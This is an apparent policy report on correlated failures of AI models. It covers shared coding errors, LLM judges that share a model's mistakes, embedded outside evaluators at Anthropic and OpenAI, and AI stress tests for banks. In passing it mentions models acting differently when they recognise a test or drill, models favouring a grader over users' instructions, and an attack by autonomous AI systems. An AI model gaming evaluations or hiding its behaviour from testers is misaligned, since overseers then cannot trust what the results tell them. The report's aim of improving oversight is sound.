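Ron and colleagues then tried every possible group of three programs, with each group's output decided by majority vote. Voting helped despite the shared errors, reducing the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group and raising the share that never failed from 56% to 68%. But the groups that did fail had about 416 failures on average, and none had more than 419. Voting removed almost all of the unusual mistakes, but not the common one when at least two of the three programs made it.

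The quality of the models also matters, not only their diversity. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, groups of five programs from different AI models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed, compared with 24% for groups from a single model. Yet the single-model groups solved more problems (94%, compared with 91%), so a regulator who looked only at the independence of errors would have preferred the less accurate groups. The single-model groups may have done better because strong models passed the study's initial filter more often and so supplied more of these groups.

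These were programming tasks with exact answers, so the numbers don't apply to lending or trading, but the results do suggest more generally that separate authorship is weak evidence that two systems will make different mistakes. Consistent with this, Ross and colleagues found that sharing a provider did not predict whether trading models would err together. A rule requiring different suppliers therefore protects against shared errors only if someone tests the particular models involved.

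Even testing cannot establish that models fail independently when failures are extremely rare. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence for life-critical software. If two models each fail once in a million cases, independence predicts a joint failure once in a trillion. Nobody can run enough realistic cases to distinguish that rate from once in a billion, which is a thousand times higher.

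### Training models to make different mistakes

A regulator could instead ask developers to build models whose mistakes do not overlap. Cohen and colleagues proved that this is sometimes possible even when all the developers start with the same dataset. They aim for a set of models that are each accurate and seldom all wrong about the same person.

The simplest method is to divide the training data. Suppose a credit bureau has 300,000 independent records and supplies three lenders. It could train one model on all the records, or three models on separate sets of 100,000. With less data, each model's chance of misjudging a particular applicant might rise from 10% to 12%. But because the models learn from separate records, the chance that all three misjudge that applicant is 0.12³, or about 0.17%, compared with 10% for the shared model. Each lender would make more errors than with the shared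 model, unless the bureau had three times as much data.

A more surprising method lets all the models learn from the same records. It needs a *replicable* learning procedure, one that would almost always make the same decision about a person if it learned from a different sample of the population while its internal random choices stayed fixed. Developers run the procedure several times with new random choices. If a single run has a chance q of misjudging someone, and ρ is the chance that a change of sample alters the decision, then for most samples:

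Chance that all k models are wrong ≤ (2q + √ρ)^k

With q at 5%, ρ at 1% and three models, the limit is 0.2³, or 0.8%, and it holds for at least 90% of possible samples. The limit shrinks exponentially as developers add models. But the data needed for the procedure grows roughly with 1/ρ² or faster, and 1/ρ² is 10,000 in this example. Cohen and colleagues therefore prefer dividing the data when there are only a few models.

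Neither method can supply evidence that the data lacks. If a qualified group makes up one in a thousand people, as in the earlier example, lenders would need about 7,000 shared records to bring the chance of missing the group entirely below 0.1%. The proofs also cover only yes-or-no decisions, so they do not apply directly to models that set prices or write text.

A practical rule for credit scoring or hiring could still be based on dividing the training data. A vendor that serves ten lenders could train ten versions of its model on different records, so that the lenders' errors overlap less without any lender having to change supplier. Auditors could check which records went into each version and then test the versions on the same cases. The vendor could evade the rule by claiming to divide the records while reusing most of them across versions, or by building all ten versions on one base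 model.

Sharing a base model can undo much of the benefit. Suppose a base model is equally likely to turn out well or badly. After a lender adapts it, a good base model has a 1% chance of misjudging a certain kind of applicant, and a bad one has a 19% chance. If three lenders separately adapt the same base model, the chance that all three misjudge the applicant is about 0.34%. If each lender starts from a separately trained base model, the chance is 0.1%. Few companies can afford to train base models, so a rule about data is realistic mainly for the narrower models that lenders and employers can build from their own records.

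## Requiring diversity among those who test AI models

Even with rules about training data, most deployers would still depend on the same few base models. But a regulator could vary who tests those models and how, which costs far less than training another model. If every tester overlooks the same flaw, it enters every product that uses the model, and each deployer can show its supervisor a clean test report. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) warns that such a failure is hard to spot because several checks appear to confirm one another.

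### From test questions to daily use

Providers test a model before they release it, and deployers should test it again in their own products. At each step, something the testers have in common can cause them all to miss the same flaws.

| Step | What happens | What testers may have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | The provider runs the model on standard questions | Questions the model saw in training, or wrong answer keys |
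| Grading | People, fixed rules or another AI model mark the answers | A grader that makes the same mistakes as the model |
| Human experts | Specialists try realistic tasks and score the model's help | The same small circle of specialists |
| Outside evaluators | Other organisations run their own tests or review the provider's | Records and tools that the provider selects |
| Deployer's checks | A bank or employer tries the finished product on its own cases | The vendor's test kit or assurances |
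| Monitoring in use | Staff and software watch for bad behaviour | Monitoring software that uses the same base model |

Experts can add variety to testing by designing their own tasks. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how specialists tried their own biological scenarios on a version of a model that answers even harmful requests. They then scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice.

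Having outsiders review a provider's tests adds less diversity than having them run their own. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI retrained it to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. OpenAI asked outsiders to comment on the method rather than repeat the work, which required equipment and skills that few organisations outside the big AI companies have. Their comments changed the procedure, but a reviewer who sees only the provider's experiments may miss a danger that those experiments did not test for.

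Outside evaluators can also all miss the same problem if they test a model at the same stage. Until recently, they often tested only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind that summer's attack on the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's autonomous systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. If five evaluators all use obviously artificial tests, a model could behave well in all of them.

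### When the grader shares the model's mistakes

An *LLM judge* is a large language model used to grade the output of another model. It can grade thousands of answers in the time a person takes to grade a few, but it may accept a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake.

Kim and colleagues measured this effect by using the most accurate model from each provider as a judge. The judge counted an answer as correct if it matched its own, and the researchers compared the resulting scores with the real ones. The error in a candidate's score has two parts:

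Judge's score − true score = share of questions where both give the same wrong answer − share where only the candidate is right

Suppose a judge that is 70% accurate grades three candidates on 1,000 questions.

| Candidate | Truly correct | Both right | Same wrong answer | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker and unrelated | 400 | 350 | 150 | 50% |
| Equally good and closely related | 700 | 680 | 270 | 95% |
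| Better and unrelated | 800 | 620 | 72 | 69% |

The best candidate loses 11 points because the judge marks down correct answers to questions that the judge itself gets wrong. The related candidate gains 25 points because it makes the same mistakes as the judge, which marks them as correct. A regulator who trusted these scores would choose the related model, even though it makes 50% more mistakes than the best one.

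The real results followed this pattern. The judges gave weaker models too much credit and stronger ones too little, and some inflated scores most for models from their own provider. Goel and colleagues also found that judges favoured models similar to themselves. A rule against models grading themselves would be too weak, because another model from the same company can be nearly as lenient.

Kim and colleagues' judges had no answer key, so the results overstate the problem for questions with known answers. A judge has less room for error when it only has to compare an answer with one that people have checked. But testers most need LLM judges for work without a key, such as long written advice, where it is hard to tell how biased the scores are.

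AI companies also use automatic graders in training. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models can increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions as training continues. If a safety test uses a similar grader, the model has in effect already been trained for that test.

A panel of judges helps only if its members differ and mark separately. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that AI agents working together can reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them. Judges should therefore record their marks before they see anyone else's.

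### What five similar evaluators are worth

The averaging formula that gives the risk floor also shows how much several similar evaluators add. For *n* evaluators whose errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is σ²[1 + (n−1)ρ]/n. The average of *m* independent evaluators would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

m = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

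With five evaluators and a correlation of 0.6:

m = 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 5 / 3.4 ≈ 1.5

A sixth evaluator of the same kind would add the equivalent of only 0.03 independent evaluators, and even a thousand would count as fewer than 1.7. Replacing one of the five with an evaluator whose errors are unrelated to the others' would raise the total to about 2. Two evaluators whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 count as 1.8, so a regulator can learn more from two dissimilar evaluators than from five similar ones.

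The formula applies to averaged scores. Evaluators often search for dangerous flaws instead, and then only one of them needs to succeed. Suppose each of five evaluators has a 30% chance of missing a flaw. If they work independently, the chance that all five miss it is about 0.2%. If they use the same method and all succeed or fail together in 60% of cases, and work independently in the rest, the correlation is also 0.6, but the chance that all five miss the flaw is about 18%.

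To estimate ρ for real evaluators, a regulator would need several of them to examine the same model for the same fault, which current arrangements rarely provide for.

### Outside testing in late 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun doing this with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

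Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic can demand redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, shows how much a company may want to remove. The report examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR disclosed this and listed which important evidence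 it could and could not discuss, but another evaluator still cannot check METR's reasoning from the published report. Such a check would be useful because METR describes much of the hidden evidence as open to several interpretations.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four evaluators. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the scope of their work at length.

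| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Apollo's own tests, training data and records of flagged behaviour |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by reward, and later its monitoring | Samples from that run and METR's own experiments |
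| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | OpenAI's tests and transcripts, and some of Transluce's tools |
| Goodfire | Faults that develop during training | The model's internal activity |

Apollo Research has a team of six for four months. It may publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that.

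Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter project, lasting six weeks from early December. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. Transluce controls its own report, subject to redactions. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

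These rights improve on the contract terms that OpenAI published in 2025, but they still fall short of the September promise. Those terms required evaluators to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything and to keep the terms confidential. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

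### How different the evaluators are

OpenAI's four evaluators differ most in method. Goodfire reads a model's internal activity, which could reveal a fault that never appears in the transcripts METR searches. But the four mostly examine different subjects, so they provide few independent opinions on the same question. If Transluce wrongly concludes that OpenAI's deception tests are sound, nobody else is assigned to review those tests.

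The four evaluators' data are much less varied, because OpenAI selects the models and records that each one sees. If the company failed to log some of its models' activity, all four evaluators could miss the same incident, however good their methods were. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring providers to keep certain records, and by giving evaluators a list of the models and records that exist so they know what to ask for.

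Outside testers are funded in different ways. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), Anthropic does not pay METR, which refuses donations from AI companies and their employees and relies on individuals, charities and public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Transluce takes no payment for its project either, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its work looks much like contracting.

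An evaluator that refuses a fee can still have other ties to the companies whose models it tests. Gyges (2026), a fierce critic of METR's arrangement with these companies, points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR accepts free use of their models and has disclosed strong social ties between some of its staff and AI company employees. Gyges also argues that a company can end a voluntary arrangement but not government supervision.

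METR's record is better than this suggests. METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report which concluded that the company's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but only because of other evidence. It called Anthropic's own evidence inadequate and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no". This is one case, but it shows that an evaluator with close ties to a company can still contradict it in public.

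For correlated failure, it matters more that Anthropic and OpenAI both use METR. If METR's methods miss a certain kind of misbehaviour, it could persist in both Claude and ChatGPT, and a bank that uses one as the fallback for the other would have little protection. The overlap is partial, since Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, while OpenAI has three other evaluators. Sharing an evaluator also makes companies easier to compare. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise.

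None of these agreements focuses on the mistakes that would matter most to a bank or an employer, such as blocking honest payments or rejecting good applicants. A model could pass every test for deception and still misjudge the same borrowers as its competitors.

### Rules that would vary the testing

Requiring **varied graders** would be the easiest rule to introduce. A regulator could require at least two LLM judges from different providers, as well as people who mark a random sample of the answers. Gradient Institute similarly recommends combining human review, rule-based checks and judges with different training. The human sample can be small. In the earlier example, marking 200 answers would put the related model's true score at about 70%, give or take 6 points, which is enough to show that the judge's score of 95% is too high. The tested model's provider should have to name the judges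 before the test. Otherwise, it could try ten and report only the two that gave the highest scores, much as bond issuers shop for ratings.

Keeping test questions secret stops providers from training their models on them. But an evaluator who tests a model on the provider's computers reveals the questions, unless the provider agrees not to keep them, as OpenAI does for some evaluators. Secrecy also stops outsiders from finding errors in the answer key. If every provider faces the same secret test, its errors affect all of them, so it would be better for two or three bodies to hold separate sets of questions and publish the old questions when they replace them.

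As with credit ratings, random assignment would stop a provider from picking the evaluator it expects to be most lenient. If one of four evaluators is lenient, a provider that knows this can choose it every time, but random assignment would select it only a quarter of the time. However, evaluators are not interchangeable. A specialist in biological weapons cannot replace a team that studies models' internal activity, so evaluators would have to be drawn at random within each speciality, where there may be only one or two candidates. Providers would also want to keep some right to reject individuals for security reasons, and could abuse that right.

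Finally, providers could pay into a **common fund** that hires the evaluators. Anthropic pays Accenture directly but has said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Money is available, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) gives an expected investment of at least $1 billion from each company over five years. A fund would weaken the link between a provider's money and a favourable result, but its managers would gain great influence over methods. If they preferred one type of test, evaluators would learn to offer it, and the evaluators' errors would become more alike. Setting aside part of the budget for unfamiliar methods would help prevent this.

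### Common standards and scarce testers

The main argument against requiring a variety of evaluators is that their results are hard to compare. Suppose one evaluator finds deceptive behaviour in 2% of its tests of model A, and another finds it in 6% of its tests of model B. A bank can't tell whether B is more deceptive or its evaluator used harder tests. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has stressed the need for repeatable tests and expertise as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

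It is too early to require every provider to test its models the same way. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled ways to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but it is hard to know whether training merely taught the model to pass them. A compulsory test with that weakness would falsely reassure every provider in the same way.

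A regulator could instead require a small set of common tests, so that results can be compared, and let evaluators choose the rest. Standardizing only how evaluators report their work would reduce variety even less. For example, Transluce will describe its access and restrictions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and doing so need not affect which tests it runs.

The shortage of qualified people is a harder limit. METR has about 35 employees, according to Gyges, and not all of them evaluate models. Placing six employees at each of the four companies in its spring exercise would take 24. If a regulator required five evaluators for every major model, new firms would probably recruit from the same few organisations and use the same software, so their errors might stay highly correlated. For now, a more realistic requirement would be two evaluators who use clearly different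 methods to examine the same important question.

Deployers could supply some of the missing variety in testing, because each has its own records. A large bank could run a new model version on last month's payments and have staff check a few hundred of the results. This could find mistakes in the work the bank needs done, though the bank cannot inspect the model's training or search for hidden goals. Firms that now rely on their vendors' assurances would first have to develop the skill to run such tests.

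## Stress-testing for simultaneous failure

In a *stress test*, firms work out how they would fare in a hypothetical crisis. Regulators can use one to explore what would happen if many firms lost the same AI model at once. US and British regulators have stress-tested banks for years, but the usual method needs some changes to cover shared AI models.

### The American test of 2009

In early 2009, investors did not know which large US banks could survive the recession. The Federal Reserve and other supervisors therefore tested the 19 largest at the same time. Together these banks held two-thirds of the US banking system's assets. The Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) describes the method, which had four main steps:

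1. Supervisors wrote two versions of the next two years. One followed the consensus of economic forecasters, and the other had a deeper and longer recession.
2. Each bank estimated its losses and income in both versions. Supervisors supplied typical loss rates, such as 18–20% on credit cards in the worse version, but a bank could use a different rate if it had evidence for it.
3. Supervisors compared the banks' estimates with their own benchmarks and adjusted them.
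4. They calculated how much capital each bank would have left at the end of 2010. *Common equity*, the shareholders' money that takes losses first, had to be more than 4% of risk-weighted assets, and a broader measure of capital more than 6%.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and $5 billion of common equity. In the worse recession it loses $9 billion and earns $6 billion, leaving $2 billion of equity, or 2% of risk-weighted assets. To have 4% in that recession, it must raise another $2 billion now, while it is still healthy enough to find investors.

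In the worse recession scenario, the 19 banks would have lost about $600 billion. Their loan loss rate would have been 9.1%, higher than in the worst years of the 1930s. Nine banks already had enough capital. The other ten were $185 billion short, but supervisors reduced that figure to $75 billion after allowing for asset sales, other steps the banks had already taken and better earnings than expected. By November those ten had added more than $77 billion of common equity, according to the Federal Reserve (2009).

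Supervisors also published each bank's results, which they normally keep secret. Bernanke (2013), in *Stress Testing Banks*, called the test one of the critical turning points of the crisis because it gave anxious investors credible figures. He was chairman of the Federal Reserve, so he was not a neutral judge. The government had also guaranteed some bank debt and offered capital to banks that could not raise it privately, so the turnaround was not due to the test alone.

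Supervisors tested every bank against the same recession so they could see how one shock would hit them all at once. But the recession was fixed in advance, so the results left out a second stage, in which the banks' own asset sales add to one another's losses. In correlated AI failures, most of the damage may occur in that second stage.

### Answering in rounds

The Bank of England tried to include the second stage in its first *system-wide exploratory scenario*, launched in June 2023. About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes and hedge funds. In the scenario, a hypothetical political crisis causes ten working days of market turmoil and bankrupts a hedge fund (Bank of England, 2024).

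In the first round, firms other than banks reported day by day what they would lose and how they would respond, while banks reported how much they would lend and trade. The Bank's staff added up the answers, scaled them up to represent the whole market and compared what firms expected of one another. The staff then told the firms about the main problems, made the scenario worse to reflect the firms' combined actions, and asked whether the firms would act differently.

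The comparison showed that the plans could not all work, which a supervisor who read only a pension scheme's plan, or only a bank's, would have missed. Insurers, pension schemes and funds would have needed about £94 billion to meet margin calls. Many expected to raise extra cash through *repo*, a form of short-term borrowing against bonds. The banks had enough money to lend, but most did not intend to provide any additional repo at the start of the crisis.

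Firms in several sectors also planned to sell sterling company bonds quickly, but banks would buy only a limited amount. The Bank concluded that this market could suffer a "jump to illiquidity", in which sellers find buyers only at much lower prices. The market for UK government bonds held up better, partly because some funds had built up larger reserves after a crisis in 2022.

These results depended on what firms owned on 31 October 2023. Hedge funds were then lending more cash than they borrowed in the repo market for government bonds. During 2024 they became large borrowers, so the same test a year later could have ended differently. Timing would be an even bigger problem for a test of AI models. The exercise took 17 months from launch to final report, and many firms would replace their model versions in that time. A regulator would need a shorter exercise that it could repeat.

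A second exercise is under way, but it covers private lending and investment in companies not listed on a stock exchange. The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) sets out a five-year global recession for 46 participants, with a final report due in 2027.

### The British argument over AI tests

Whether to run such an exercise for AI has become a political question in the UK. In the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), an MP asked Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, whether anyone had planned for a market crash driven by AI. Hall replied that the first system-wide exercise had not covered AI but that a future one definitely could.

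Hall described two ways AI trading could go wrong. First, a model might have a hidden flaw that emerges only when market conditions change. The managers responsible for the model can guard against that by examining it closely and having a way to switch it off. Second, the models might be so good that traders without them give up, leaving a very efficient market that depends on one kind of model. Hall compared this to LTCM in 1998, whose risks, he said, were far too large even though its model had not become wrong. Inspecting any single model would not reveal the second danger, and Hall admitted that the diversity of a whole market is hard to monitor.

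The Treasury Committee's report, published on 20 January 2026 (UK Parliament, *AI in financial services*, 2025), accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach and recommended that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority conduct AI-specific stress tests. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the criticism on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). She agreed that stress tests were valuable for understanding AI but did not promise a separate one. Instead, she said the Bank would study a range of possible futures for AI and use them in its existing stress tests, including system-wide ones. It would also add AI scenarios to its cyber and operational tests and work with other countries on simulations of herding by AI traders.

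The cyber and operational tests are the Bank's closest equivalent to a test of model outages. Hall explained that they start with the assumed failure of an important service and check whether firms' back-ups are ready and can handle the volume. They also bring firms together, because the best choice for one firm may not be best for the system. The 2024 test involved a suspected cyber-attack on settlement, the stage of a transaction when money and securities change hands. FIN.'s *BoE sets out thematic findings from 2024 Cyber Stress Test* reports that participants had mature response plans but did not fully understand how the effects could lead to financial instability.

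In its July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England wrote that these tests would probably need to give more weight to failures at many firms at once. Its main concern was that AI had become much better at finding weaknesses in software. Mozilla, for example, fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about twenty times its usual number. Attackers can exploit such weaknesses, and firms that hurry to fix them can cause outages themselves. In the middle of three scenarios the Bank considered, large firms defend themselves well but still suffer together because a smaller supplier they share fails.

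On 21 October, Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that turmoil caused by AI was among the options for the Bank's next system-wide exercise. A person familiar with the matter said the Bank had not decided. The current exercise treats AI as an investment and includes a fall in the value of AI companies. If an AI exercise begins after the current one ends and takes as long as the first system-wide exercise, it will not report before 2028.

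Breeden's approach makes sense for outages. A customer whose payment fails does not care whether an AI model or a power cut caused it, and a separate test would duplicate much of the existing one. The committee's case is stronger for AI models that keep running but make bad decisions, because a test that begins with an outage cannot show how long a hundred firms would take to notice the errors.

### Project Logos

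The herding simulations are further from practical use. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and the Bundesbank are building a simulated financial market in which AI agents manage portfolios (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026). Some agents follow fixed rules and others use large language models. Researchers will observe how the language models interpret information, divide money between investments and respond to constraints.

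BIS's *Project Logos* aims to find out what makes agents act alike, whether they amplify a crisis, and what interventions change their behaviour, according to a poster for the project. The researchers plan to produce a prototype and a report. BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026 and gave no results.

The agents with fixed rules help show why the language models sell at the same time. If both kinds of agent sell together, the cause may be their situation, such as a shared limit on losses, and replacing the language models would not help. If only the language models sell together, the models themselves are the more likely cause. Earlier market experiments mostly compared AI traders with people or with traders who acted at random, which makes these two explanations harder to separate.

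Project Logos's agents will not be the ones that real firms use, which have their own instructions, data and risk limits. The simulation could still help a regulator choose which situations to put to real firms, because it can easily run thousands of crises, whereas 50 firms can work through only one or two.

### A test with three scenarios

A regulator could combine the common scenario of the 2009 test with the rounds of the British exercise:

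1. Choose one service, such as retail payments, and use a register of AI models to pick the firms and providers that matter most to it.
2. Give every firm the same event at the same time. Ask what it would do in the first hour, day and week.
3. Add up the answers and look for plans that cannot all work.
4. Tell the firms what the others intend to do, without naming them, and let them answer again.
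5. Make some firms carry out their plans on a real day's work, since the British exercise showed how optimistic a written plan can be.

The regulator would repeat these steps for three events: a model becomes unavailable, a model keeps running but produces wrong outputs, and many AI agents react to the same false information.

The regulator should publish only combined results, not results for each bank as in the 2009 stress tests. A bank that was short of capital in 2009 had a deadline for raising it and could apply for public money, so naming it did not leave investors unsure how the shortfall would be covered. Naming the banks that have no working fallback would mainly help attackers.

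### When a model becomes unavailable

Suppose 100 firms take part in a stress test and 45 of them use the same model for payments. Of these 45, 27 have a fallback and 18 do not. According to the firms' own plans, 18 would have to stop processing payments if the model failed. But nine of the fallbacks rely on the same provider as the main model and would fail with it, which raises the number of firms that stop from 18 to 27.

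The second round can make the result worse because the remaining 18 firms all switch providers on the same morning. If 12 of them turn to the same second provider and it has room for only seven, five more firms stop.

| What the regulator has checked | Firms that stop | Firms that carry on using a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Whether each firm has a fallback | 18 | 27 |
| Whether the fallback uses the same provider | 27 | 18 |
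| Whether the second provider has room for everyone | 32 | 13 |

A further round would cover the 55 firms that do not use the model, because some of them will be waiting for payments from the 32 that have stopped. The regulator should also weight the results by firm size, since 32 small lenders might handle 2% of payments and two large banks 30%.

These numbers apply only if everything the provider sells fails. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, but not its older ones. The order took effect on 12 June, and the models returned on 1 July, as Lawfare recounted that October. A firm whose fallback was an older Anthropic model could presumably have carried on. In a similar withdrawal, the nine firms in the example with fallbacks from the same provider would keep working, and 18 firms would stop in the first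 round instead of 27.

In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in less than two hours, but staff had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand. A second AI provider would not have helped a bank whose own computers would not start. The regulator should therefore run this scenario with at least three causes: the withdrawal of one model, the failure of a whole provider, and the failure of something that both the main system and the fallback depend on.

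The length of an outage matters as much as its cause. Suppose a bank's fallback can process 60% of its normal work. After one day, the backlog is 0.4 days of work, which staff might clear over a weekend. After 19 days, the length of the Anthropic withdrawal, the backlog is 7.6 days of work. If the restored model can handle 20% more than the normal load, clearing that backlog takes another 38 days. A fallback that passes a one-day test may therefore be useless in a long interruption, and engineers cannot shorten an interruption that a government has ordered.

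### Working out whether failures are connected

In a real emergency, people may not know the cause at the start. The Associated Press reported that between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, while a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the country. Many people suspected a common cause, but the government and the companies said they had no evidence of a link or a cyber-attack.

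Clusters of outages can easily occur by chance. Suppose 100 large organisations each have a serious outage once every two years on average, at random times. That makes about one outage a week across the group, but there is about a 58% chance that at least one week of the year contains four or more.

Chance may not fully explain what happened in November. The US director of national intelligence blamed the security agency's outage on work to patch software flaws, and many organisations were hurrying to patch flaws that AI had found. Firms under the same pressure can make separate mistakes in the same week without sharing a supplier or a faulty model. The Bank of England had warned of something similar in July.

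A stress test should begin with incomplete and partly contradictory reports, and the regulator should measure how long participants take to work out what has happened. A wrong diagnosis can make the disruption worse. If firms treat a shared failure as a series of local ones, they may switch to systems that are about to fail too. If they mistake coincidental failures for an attack, they may disconnect from one another and block payments that would have gone through.

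### When a model is silently wrong

None of the three events tested what firms do about a model that runs normally but gives bad answers. To find out, a regulator could ask each bank to run a copy of its payment-screening system on recent cases, with some of the model's answers secretly changed. For example, the altered system might release suspicious payments whenever the receiving account is less than a month old. The staff who review its decisions would know it was an exercise but not what was wrong.

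The regulator would record when each bank noticed the problem, whether it correctly traced it to the model, and whether it told anyone else. The last point may matter most. Suppose a model normally makes the wrong decision in 1% of cases and a flaw raises this to 1.5%. Each of the 45 banks that use it checks 500 decisions a day, so a bank that normally finds about five errors will now find seven or eight. The daily number usually varies by about two either way, so few people would be alarmed.

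If the 45 banks combined their results, they would have 22,500 checks a day. The flaw would raise the expected number of daily errors from 225 to about 338, while normal variation is about 15 either way. The banks would therefore see on the first day a flaw that was almost undetectable at any one of them. Real banks have different customers and normal error rates, so the signal would be less clear, but a shared reporting line could still be more useful than another round of checks at each bank.

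The exercise continues after the banks notice the flaw. If all 45 switch off the faulty model on the same afternoon, they create the outage from the first scenario, with the same shortage of fallbacks. They might do less harm by keeping the model for low-value payments and sending the rest to staff. The regulator should also include a false alarm, because banks that learn to switch off a model at the first sign of trouble could cause more disruption than the flaws would.

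Finally, the banks would have to find and correct the bad decisions already made. A bank that did not record which model version handled each payment may have to review all payments since it was last sure the model worked.

### When many agents react to one false signal

For the third scenario, the regulator would send a false report to copies of the AI agents that firms use for trading or managing cash. The report might describe an invented bank that cannot repay its bonds. Firms would have to isolate the exercise from real markets and news feeds, because a leaked story about a real bank could cause a panic.

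The regulator should also test the agents in the same market without the false report, to show how much of their behaviour the report explains. Suppose they sell £650 million of the bank's bonds within an hour of reading the report, but only £50 million without it. The report then accounts for £600 million of sales. If other investors would buy only £200 million at close to the current price, the price has to fall. The regulator calculates the new price, shows it to the agents and lets them act again.

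The second round largely determines whether the scenario is dangerous. Some agents may buy the bonds because they are now cheap, which stops the fall. Others may take the lower price as confirmation of the report and sell more. A test with a single round would give the same result in both cases. The regulator would also need to repeat the test many times, since even identical copies of a model can make different choices when a decision is close.

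This scenario is the least urgent of the three for trading. The Bank of England found that trading firms used their more autonomous AI systems mainly for research, coding support, surveillance and other lower-risk tasks, so there may be few live trading agents to test. It warns that firms may start to rely on such systems more directly if they outperform older models. A small annual exercise would at least show when firms have done so.

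### Preparing for the test instead of the crisis

Firms prepare for the crises they expect to be tested on. *DFAST monoculture is its own test*, a commentary on the annual US bank stress tests that followed the 2009 exercise, cites 2017 research that found the tests had become predictable. Banks' loan losses in the bad scenario almost perfectly predicted their losses in the very bad one, so the second scenario added little information. The researchers warned that banks could arrange their business to do well in the tests while neglecting more unusual risks.

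An AI test has the same weakness. If firms know that the regulator will always switch off the most popular model, they will all arrange fallbacks for that model and may ignore the software that connects it to their payment systems. The regulator could announce which service it will test but keep the cause of the failure secret until the day. But firms know their own systems best, and without their help a regulator might invent a crisis that could not happen. Participants in the Bank of England's second exercise helped to design its scenario. As a compromise, the regulator could develop a dozen scenarios with the firms and draw one at random.

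Bernanke conceded in 2013 that no set of scenarios could cover every risk, which was one reason for banks to hold plenty of capital anyway. The equivalent for an AI outage is a fallback that works whatever the cause, such as a simple set of rules running on separate computers.

### Agents that behave differently in a simulation

An AI agent may behave differently if it recognises a drill, just as a model may if it recognises an evaluator's test. An invented bank, a suspiciously neat price history or a market with no other news could reveal the drill.

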